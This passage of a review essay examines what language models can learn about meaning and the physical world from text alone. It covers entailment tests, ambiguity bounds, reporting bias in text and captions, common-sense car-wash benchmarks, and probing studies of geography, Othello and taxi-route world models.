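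Real speakers don't talk like this. The second version of the proof has speakers who try to be informative and brief, following principles that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. The test becomes

p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y again) / p(y, then end)

Roughly, x entails y if saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later reported that this test needed a correction, because its equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x, which leads to false findings of entailment.

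Even if sentences have the right probabilities in principle, those probabilities are difficult to estimate. Applying the test to four-word sentences by counting alone would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A language model might avoid this by estimating the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make those estimates accurate for sentences as unusual as "John has a cat. John has a cat."

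Merrill and colleagues tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. The models' probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and better models generally did better. The theory predicts that speakers avoid saying what already follows from what they have said, so entailed sentences should be less probable. On these collections, however, the models gave them a higher probability.

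The likely reason is that people repeat and summarize what they have said. One restaurant review in the study lists several faults in the oysters and then adds that the writer was "fairly disappointed" in them. Across six sources, including books, news and Wikipedia, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. Merrill and colleagues estimate that this rate would be about 0.001% if speakers always avoided redundancy. They also mention that the models may instead be systematically misjudging the probabilities. Either way, the probabilities contain information about entailment, but the theory of speakers that the proof relies on is wrong in an important respect.

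A more general theorem in the 2022 paper doesn't depend on Grice and applies to any relation between sentences, such as entailment. Suppose that whenever two interpretations of a language disagree about the relation, they lead speakers to produce some text with different probabilities. Then a test for the relation exists, though the theorem doesn't provide it or guarantee that a computer could run it. The theorem also doesn't help distinguish the mirror universe from ours, because swapping left and right doesn't change which sentences follow from which.

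### How much one utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell ask how often a listener who has only the words of a single utterance can work out what the speaker meant. They write M for the meaning the speaker intends, U for the utterance, and C for the context, which includes everything except the current utterance, even the earlier conversation.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H. For equally likely possibilities, entropy in bits is the number of times you would have to halve the set to get down to one, so four possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows the utterance. It splits into two parts:

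H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part remains even for someone who knows both the words and the context. The second part is what the context resolves for someone who already knows the words.

Suppose a café sells small tea, large tea, small coffee and large coffee, and a customer is equally likely to want any of them. She says "Tea, please" and puts her own large cup on the counter. Before she speaks, the uncertainty about her order is 2 bits. Her words rule out coffee, so H(M|U) is 1 bit. The cup shows that she wants a large one, so H(M|U,C) is 0 and I(M;C|U) is 1 bit.

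To get from uncertainty to accuracy, Cheng and Cotterell use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose a listener guesses the meaning and is right with probability p. Someone could then tell them the true meaning in two steps. The first is to say whether the guess was right, which takes h(p) bits on average, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). If it was wrong, the second step is to say which of the other meanings was correct. With k possible meanings, this takes at most log₂(k−1) bits. The two steps together must cover all the uncertainty that the utterance left:

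H(M|U) ≤ h(p) + (1−p) log₂(k−1)

Rearranged, this is a ceiling on accuracy:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − h(p)) / log₂(k−1)

Since processing can't add information, the ceiling holds for a model of any size.

For the café, k is 4 and H(M|U) is 1, so the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.81. But a listener who hears only "Tea, please" can only guess the size, and will be right half the time. The bound is loose here because it takes account only of the amount of uncertainty, not how that uncertainty is distributed among the meanings. If one meaning had a probability of 81% given the words, and the other three shared the rest equally, the uncertainty would also be about 1 bit, but the best guess would be right 81% of the time.

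### Pronouns and colours

Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can infer it. Someone who wants chewing gum after dinner can ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 short television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, about a fifth of which were dropped. The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant.

A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell give the theoretical ceiling as 0.93 in a figure caption and 0.94 in the text. Using a random sample of 50,000 subtitles, they then trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the internal states of six models, three text-only and three vision-language, with 2 to 14 billion parameters (weights). None of the models reached the ceiling or did much better than the baseline.

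This is a weaker test of the theorem than it seems. Cheng and Cotterell count only thirteen possible utterances, one for each pronoun and one for a dropped pronoun, so they appear to have ignored the rest of the sentence when calculating the ceiling. The models could read the whole sentence, and the other words can contain clues about who is meant, so the models' true ceiling may be higher. The more interesting finding is that the models gained so little from those words.

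The second experiment used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips, and one describes a chip so that the other can pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the second person picked the right chip. The models had to locate the colour in a three-dimensional colour space, with each axis running from 0 to 1, given only a description such as "darkish red". A guess within a distance of 0.2 counted as correct. The calculated ceiling was 0.70, and all six models stayed below it.

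Colours vary continuously, so this ceiling needs a different proof, and the proof has a gap. Cheng and Cotterell place landmarks in the space, assign each colour to its nearest landmark, and apply the earlier bound to guessing the landmark. They assume that a guess close enough to the true colour always has the same nearest landmark. This fails for colours about halfway between two landmarks. For example, meanings might lie on a line from 0 to 1, with landmarks at 0, 0.5 and 1 and an allowed error of 0.25. If an utterance reveals only that the meaning is between 0.15 and 0.35, with every value equally likely, a guess of 0.25 is always close enough, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 77%. So 0.70 is best read as an estimate, not a proven limit. The proof for a finite set of meanings, such as pronouns, doesn't have this problem.

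### One sentence and a whole corpus

Cheng and Cotterell describe their result as a limit on what a system can learn from text, however much it reads. This is right for a single utterance without its context, but the limit depends on what information the listener has when guessing, and it applies to every kind of listener. A model given only the words "Tea, please" can't tell what size the customer wants, no matter how much it has read. Neither can a barista with her back to the counter, or a model trained on millions of photographs of cups. In the experiments, the vision-language models had the same ceilings as the text-only ones because all of them received only the words.

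Cheng and Cotterell trained their small networks on subtitles labelled with the correct pronoun, an advantage that models trained on ordinary text don't have. A model that learns only from text has to work out the connection between words and intentions without such labels, and the theorem doesn't address whether it can.

Much of the context that the theorem removes also appears in writing. In a novel, the sentence before "Tea, please" may mention the large cup. A model that reads both sentences gets the missing bit without seeing the cup. In the notation above, the earlier sentence has moved from C to U, so H(M|U) falls to 0. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work. The relevant uncertainty could be far smaller for a chatbot with a long conversation or a whole report in its prompt than for a subtitle.

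Learning a fact about the world is different because a reader can combine evidence from many ambiguous sentences. Suppose the customer always orders the same size, and people sometimes hint at it when they mention her. Each hint points to the right size only 60% of the time, but a reader who goes with the majority of 101 independent hints will be right about 98% of the time. If the 101 hints are all copies of one original, the reader will be right only 60% of the time.

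## What people do not write down

Going with the majority of 101 hints worked because each hint was more likely to be right than wrong. That isn't true of colour words next to "banana", because people mostly mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Someone who counted these words could conclude that most bananas are green, and reading more text would make them more certain. This is reporting bias, the difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it.

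For any kind of event:

share of the text ∝ how often it happens × how likely people are to mention it

Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. Out of 10,000 bananas, writers mention the colour of 95 of the 9,500 yellow ones and 200 of the 500 green ones. So 200 of the 295 colour mentions, about 68%, are "green".

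Anyone who knew the two mention rates could correct the counts by dividing 95 by 0.01 and 200 by 0.4. But the rates can't be inferred from the counts, which would be the same if 68% of bananas were green and writers mentioned the colour of about 3% of all bananas. A larger corpus would make the 68% estimate more precise but no closer to the true 5%.

The imbalance is greater in real books than in the example. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, so "green banana" makes up about 81% of the combined uses of the two phrases.

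### Why people leave out the obvious

Paul Grice's maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In "I ate a yellow banana", the word "yellow" adds no information, and the listener may wonder why the speaker included it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, add that people write about what interests others, so rarity alone doesn't determine what they mention. A report on a forest fire gives the number of houses destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. A scratch on someone's left arm is unusual, but hardly anyone would mention it.

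Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, measured the mention rate directly. They showed 43 Dutch-speaking students six objects at a time and asked them to describe one so that a partner could pick it out. No other object was the same kind as the target, so a name such as "the tomato" was always enough. The less typical the target's colour, the more often the students mentioned it anyway. In a second experiment, the effect was stronger for objects with simple shapes, which are harder to recognise without their usual colour.

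### Murder and breathing

Gordon and Van Durme were concerned about programs that collected general knowledge by counting statements in text. One such program found about 935,000 pieces of text implying that people can have eyes, but only 1,568 implying that they can have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times, or 1.9 million with "inhaled" and "exhaled" included.

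Their figures for accidents give a rough idea of how much mention rates can differ. In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Per crash, that is about 2,700 times as many mentions. (The comparison is loose, since the web text also covers other years and countries.)

A neural network might do better than word counts because it can generalise. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared three early models with published statistics on how often people do things such as blink, eat, marry and die. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. Word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77. The models estimated the frequency of some common actions, such as eating, more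 accurately than the counts did, but they exaggerated rare ones even more. When BERT filled the gap in "The person ___.", it gave "died" and "dies" a combined probability of 22%.

A model that scores "The person died" above "The person breathed" is not necessarily wrong, because it is trained to predict text, and the first sentence may well be more common in text. Shwartz and Choi say that a model's scores do not estimate how often events actually happen. A fairer test is to give the model a sentence about what is generally true.

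### The colour of most bananas

Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, then had models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". In Google Books, a colour word came before the object's name 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of the time for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts, as Grice's maxim predicts. For one-colour objects, the models' answers had a correlation of 40 with people's ratings and 63 with the word counts, where 100 is perfect agreement. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias "inherently limits" training on text alone.

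About a year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger text-only models, and their results contradicted this conclusion for colours (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*). For objects with one typical colour, word counts gave the right colour 44% of the time. After seeing five example questions with answers, GPT-3 was right 82% of the time and Google's PaLM 81%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and considered only one a clear mistake (it said that picnic baskets are red). As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion weights, its answers moved closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the word counts.

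Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how "most" affects a sentence, or may remember longer passages that state the typical colour. Either would fit the formula, because the mention rate depends on the kind of sentence. Someone who starts a sentence with "Most bananas are" is stating a general rule and will probably finish with "yellow". Counting pairs of neighbouring words mixes these sentences with stories about shopping, but a large enough model can distinguish them.

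### Where text contains the obvious

What counts as obvious depends on the reader. Toddlers learn from picture books that bananas are yellow, and students learn from anatomy textbooks that people have a spleen. A programmer writing a calendar program has to specify that a week has seven days, because the computer won't supply that fact. How much of this writing ends up in a corpus depends partly on which pages developers keep.

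Everyday speech to children tends to leave out the typical features of things. *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* examined nearly 2,000 adjective-noun pairs in parents' speech and found that the adjectives mostly marked unusual features, as in "purple carrot". *Remarkable Features* (2023), a University of Chicago dissertation, found the same tendency in children's own speech.

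Text also implies obvious facts. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme thought that some knowledge is never stated, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. They may be right about explicit statements, but text can still imply this fact, as detective novels do when a suspect has an alibi.

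Readers can also learn from what writers leave out. A reader who knows that writers mention when a banana is green can assume that a plain "banana" is yellow. People write "an Egyptian-born Canadian" but seldom "a Canadian-born Canadian", so a Canadian whose birthplace nobody mentions was probably born in Canada. To make these inferences, a reader must first know writers' habits, and can learn them from text that states the general rule.

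The models of 2020 couldn't make much use of such clues. Shwartz and Choi tried adding sentences like "but it didn't" to a test in which models chose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The largest GPT-2's score went from 61% to 60%, while always choosing the more common answer scored 55%. One problem was that the models handled negation poorly. For example, a model could rate it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water.

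### Captions have the same gaps

Training on images can reduce the problem, since a photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anyone mentions it. Paik and colleagues trained small networks to read typical colours from the internal states of several models. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and about 0.55 for the best text-only model.

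But the images didn't remove the bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that models trained with images still matched the colours in Wikipedia's text better than they matched people's ratings. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), CLIP-type models agreed with people about the colour of bananas but tended to put apples at a particular shade of blue, which seems to be their default when uncertain.

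Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied information that captions leave out. They used Grice's maxims to predict four gaps:

- **Spatial:** people write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" makes the position sound important and leaves open whose left it is.
- **Counting:** "a group of cats" is usually enough, and saves the effort of counting to six.
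- **Negation:** nobody captions a picture of a cat and a dog with "there are no parrots".
- **Temporal:** if a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will fall afterwards.

They searched training data for words such as "under", "two", "not" and "before", then checked samples by hand to exclude phrases like "jeans under $25". The table gives their estimates of how many texts contain each kind of information about the image. LAION is a collection of about two billion images with captions from the web. Paid annotators wrote the captions in COCO. The last two rows cover the training data of two open vision-language models.

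| Data | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on multiple-choice questions about images, plus some direct counting questions. People answered every question correctly, and the open models scored 54 points lower on average. This average appears to cover ten models, six of them versions of OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP trained on LAION. The best of the ten, a version of Molmo, scored about 27 points below people. OpenCLIP scored close to chance on spatial questions and well below it on negation, getting 11% to 16% when guessing would give 25%. Each negation question offered four captions of the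 form "a photo of a dog that is not brown". Three were wrong because the dog did have the feature, and a model that ignores "not" tends to choose one of those three.

Larger models and more training data didn't close the gaps. Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, spatial and temporal scores did not improve, negation scores improved very slightly, and counting scores improved too slowly to reach human level with any realistic amount of computing. Adding translated captions from other languages raised the negation score from 11.5% to 15.5% but lowered the other three. Kamath and colleagues take this to mean that speakers of all languages leave out the same things, but one model is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

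Images don't help a model learn what their captions leave out. Suppose a photograph shows six cats and the caption is "a group of cats". A model that can't count will match the caption just as well as one that can, so training on this pair doesn't connect "six" with six things. Colour is easier because captions mention it often and it looks similar on different objects. A model can learn "yellow" from taxis and apply it to bananas. "Before" is harder because "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

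Scarcity is probably only part of the explanation, since even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million. Kamath and colleagues point out that when a caption includes "left of", it usually names the main objects too, so OpenCLIP can pick the right image without using the preposition. This is a weakness of training a model to match images with captions, and the title's claim about scale is less certain for models that generate text. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 62% on spatial questions and the smaller one 38%. Some 2024 models with non-public training data scored above 97% on the spatial questions, though the best score on negation was 65%.

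Changing the instructions to annotators worked better. People can easily write down negation, counts, and spatial and temporal information, but they need a reason to. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Compared with COCO's instructions, asking for all four kinds of information raised the share of captions with negation from 2% to 52%, temporal information from 2% to 44%, counting from 23% to 39%, and spatial information from 8% to 14%. Asking only for longer captions roughly doubled spatial information and counting but produced no negation or temporal information.

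The benefit for models is less certain. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect captions on a large scale, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on existing data in which 39% of examples involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

### Everyday requirements in 2026

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 53 models in which only five consistently said to drive. The other models' failure looks like an effect of reporting bias, since hardly anyone writes that the car has to be at the car wash.

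Li and colleagues point out that a model could also get such questions right just by favoring the more cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the unstated requirement and reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the requirement in every trial where it held, but also in 18% of trials where it did not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%, and for human raters 96% and 10%. One of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did slightly better than the raters overall. All ten applied a requirement that did not hold more often than they missed one that did, which is hard to explain if they had never learned the requirements. In a broader but less controlled test, questions of the car-wash type, where something has to be present, were still the hardest, with 61.5% correct compared with 82% to 93% for other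 types.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models on 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but contain an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. This score doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that had already caused a model to fail.

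They argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. When they asked four models about the same facts without the distracting task, the models corrected over 90% of their earlier failures. This was to be expected, because they asked only about cases in which the model had noticed the problem and carried on anyway. There is better evidence from a general instruction to check first whether a task is feasible, which substantially raised the scores of both models they tried it on, across all the requests. Reporting bias may still play a part. People who plan a trip to the car wash don't write down that they checked whether the car needed to come, so a model can learn from text that washing a car there requires bringing it, but see few examples of anyone using that fact.

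## What models learn about the physical world from text

Writers often mention neighbouring towns together, in stories about journeys, floods and football matches, though they seldom state the distance between them. Even a program that only counts words can use this pattern. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) describes a study of *The Lord of the Rings* that used latent semantic analysis, an old method that treats words as similar if they occur in similar passages. The method recovered a map of Middle Earth, although the text doesn't spell out the full layout.

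Middle Earth is fictional, so a map of it can only reflect what Tolkien wrote. A map recovered from newspapers and encyclopedias also reflects what people wrote, and it resembles the Earth because most of them were right about where things are.

The appearance of things may also leave traces in text. Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) proposed in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts. Researchers usually test whether language models pick up these traces by examining the numbers inside the models.

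### Probing for places and dates

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an internal state. Probing means fitting a simple formula that predicts a known quantity from these states. If the formula also works on examples not used to fit it, the states contain information about the quantity.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places, such as "Caspian Sea", through the base models of Meta's Llama 2 family. They saved the internal states at the end of each name and fitted

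predicted latitude and longitude = internal state × W

where W is a table of weights. They chose W to make the squared error small on some of the places, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the rest. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for schools, bridges and other sites in New York City, most of which are obscure. For dates, R² was 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Asking the model for the location made almost no difference, so it seems to compute roughly where a place is even when the prompt doesn't ask.

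A high score can mislead, because the probe may have learned the geography rather than the model. If the model's internal states recorded only which country a place is in, a probe fitted to true coordinates could learn one position per country and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving a whole country out when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would give 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, and they accept that the model might still be using groupings that cross borders, such as regions.

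*World Properties without World Models* (2026) poses a stronger challenge by repeating the test with static word vectors, which give each word or name one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. For unambiguous names, these vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, matching Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and the smallest Llama 2 on year of death. No method, including the language models, worked well when the probe had to predict the coordinates of places on a continent excluded from its fitting data.

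Text contains much of the world's geography, and fairly simple counting can extract it. This is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of a "world model" that only a large network could build. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds the same kinds of information in current models, using only the vectors they output.

Probing also can't show whether a model uses the information in its internal states. A probe only measures what someone could predict from those states, and information can be present there without affecting what the model does. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the states and see whether the output changes.

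### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move turns over the opposing discs it traps in a line, so a square can change colour many times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million random games. Its only input was a list of squares, such as "C4", without the rules or any description of the board.

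The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, since the error rate was only 0.02% even when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a single table of weights as in the formula above, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Next, they altered the internal states until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it was using its record of the board.

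The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works if it is trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so the network doesn't need to track which discs are black and which are white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a method that needs no labelled boards, and several types of model identified the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy.

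Othello is an unusually favourable case, though, because the list of moves determines the position of every disc. English text doesn't determine the state of the world in this way, and people leave out much of what they take to be obvious.

### Colours, directions and kinds of object

Colour is a harder test. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared three early text-only models with a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. The colour words came from 51 people who had each named 330 coloured chips.

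For each pair of the 18 most common colour words, Abdou and colleagues measured how similar the words were in the models' internal states and how similar the two colours look. The rank correlation between these measures was fairly weak, around 0.25 for words in context, but better than chance. They also fitted a linear map from the models' representations of the words to the colours. It explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variance than a map fitted to randomly shuffled colours. Warm colours such as red fitted better than cool ones.

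Much of this doesn't require a neural network either. On the second test, counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72, and static word vectors scored 0.72. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that "red" may simply occur with "orange" more often than with "green".

They also describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character marking a position. After a few examples of what some direction words meant in the grid, language models could apply related words that the examples hadn't covered to grids they hadn't seen. A similar test worked with colour names and the number codes that computers use for colours. The examples serve the same purpose as the camera in the mirror universe. The models had already learned from text how the directions relate to each other, so a few labelled cases were enough for them to map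 the whole set of directions onto the grid.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) extend this to ordinary descriptions in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They read the positions of objects from models' internal states, and their interventions suggest that the models use these positions.

Models also learn a good deal from text about which objects are alike. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 descriptions such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and asked for the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact word expected 89% of the time. They then used the model's internal states for these descriptions to predict which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. The predictions were correct 52% of the time,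 compared with 43% for static word vectors and 33% for guessing. People don't always agree on these choices, so a perfect score isn't possible.

### Maps with impossible streets

Most of these tests check one fact at a time, so a model could pass them by getting each fact nearly right, even if those facts are inconsistent with one another.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how checking whether a model's moves are legal can overstate what it has learned. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. To detect this failure, a test has to follow the game far enough for differences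 between boards to affect which moves are legal.

Researchers turned Manhattan taxi rides into lists of compass directions and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real rides. It nearly always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of its routes for new journeys were the shortest possible. A probe identified the current intersection from the network's internal states 91% of the time.

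Vafa and colleagues' new test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Both routes can continue in the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for each. The network scored 0.10 out of 1. When the researchers reconstructed the maps implied by the networks' directions, they found streets running in physically impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional random mistakes don't explain this, because adding them to true routes at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

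Because of this incoherence, the model handled detours poorly. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%.

A network trained on random walks through the city did much better. It scored 0.50 on the test with pairs of routes, and 97% of its routes were valid even when half the turns were random detours. The pattern was the same for Othello. The network trained on random games had a largely coherent model of the board, while one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that led to the same position as different.

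Ordinary text is probably more like the championship games. People write for a purpose and stick to familiar situations, so a corpus may contain plenty of evidence about the usual cases and little about what would happen in unusual ones. But the random walks also supplied 4.7 billion tokens, compared with 120 million, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

Physical laws seem even harder to recover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network trained on the paths of planets predicted those paths accurately. But when researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

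*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) borrows names for these differences. A "map" is a fixed arrangement, an "orrery" shows how things change over time, and a "simulator" includes the laws behind the changes. The results for places and colours concern maps. The planet network worked like an orrery but was not a simulator. It was not trained on physics books, whereas a language model can learn Newton's law because people wrote it down. The experiment is therefore evidence about discovering laws from observations, but little evidence about whether a chatbot can answer questions on gravity.

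### Smell, touch and movement

Psychologists have collected thousands of people's answers to questions such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to four chatbots. The questions covered about 4,442 words and 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Six were about the senses, and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or torso.

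For each dimension, they compared how well a model's ratings agreed with individual people's and how well people's ratings agreed with each other. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Images in training | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
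| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The standard is rather lenient. Where people disagree a lot, a model has to agree with them only a little to meet it, and a model that gives roughly average ratings may agree with individuals more than they agree with each other. This leniency makes the low counts for the senses and movement more striking.

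GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 may not come from training on images, because the two models also differ in size, training text and post-training. GPT-4 also improved on the non-sensory dimensions and on two dimensions of movement, which still pictures show only indirectly. Gemini was trained on images too, but did not reach the standard on any sensory dimension. Xu, Peng and colleagues do report that the models trained on images were closer to people on dimensions related to vision. This fits the idea that images help, but a comparison of these four models can't separate the effect of images from everything else.

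A second analysis compared models with people on the overall pattern of similarities among words, for example whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two OpenAI models together, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, agreement was about 0.23 lower for both the senses and movement. The models recovered movement poorly throughout, while the result for the senses depended on the model and the measure.

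These models date from around 2023, and their scores also depend on how well they handle a rating scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on similar questions. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.51 for hand actions to −0.08 for vision. The negative score is odd for a model that accepts images, and it suggests that the ratings didn't capture everything the model had learned about what things look like.

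Wu, Conde and colleagues then trained the model further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. On a separate set of words, the correlation rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven dimensions. Taste improved least, to 0.56. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the English ratings, even for movement. Ratings of a couple of thousand words can't teach a model what each of the other words feels like, so the model must already have had much of the relevant information. However, training on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form barely improved the ratings, so part of the gain came from practising the task.

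### Free association and direct questions

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares the associations that people and language models give for abstract nouns. When asked what "art" brings to mind, for example, people mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The study asked 21 models for four associations with each of 293 abstract nouns. It sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and associations between words. It then checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns.

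The highest correlation for any model was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. They mentioned the senses about as often as people, but for different nouns. A second experiment with other words and categories gave almost the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the models were more like each other than like people.

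The human figures are group averages, which smooth out individual quirks, so one person answering repeatedly would presumably also score lower than 0.97. But quirks would not push all the models in the same direction.

The models did much better when asked directly. A third experiment used people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and here larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them but, when answering freely, don't draw on them as people do. Results on the car-wash questions were similar.

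It isn't clear that learning from text alone causes this gap. Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the effects of images and post-training, and neither closed the gap. A person asked about "adventure" may recall a holiday, but a model has no holidays to recall, even if it has been given images. It could invent one, but the instructions didn't ask it to.

### Visual reasoning from code and mathematics

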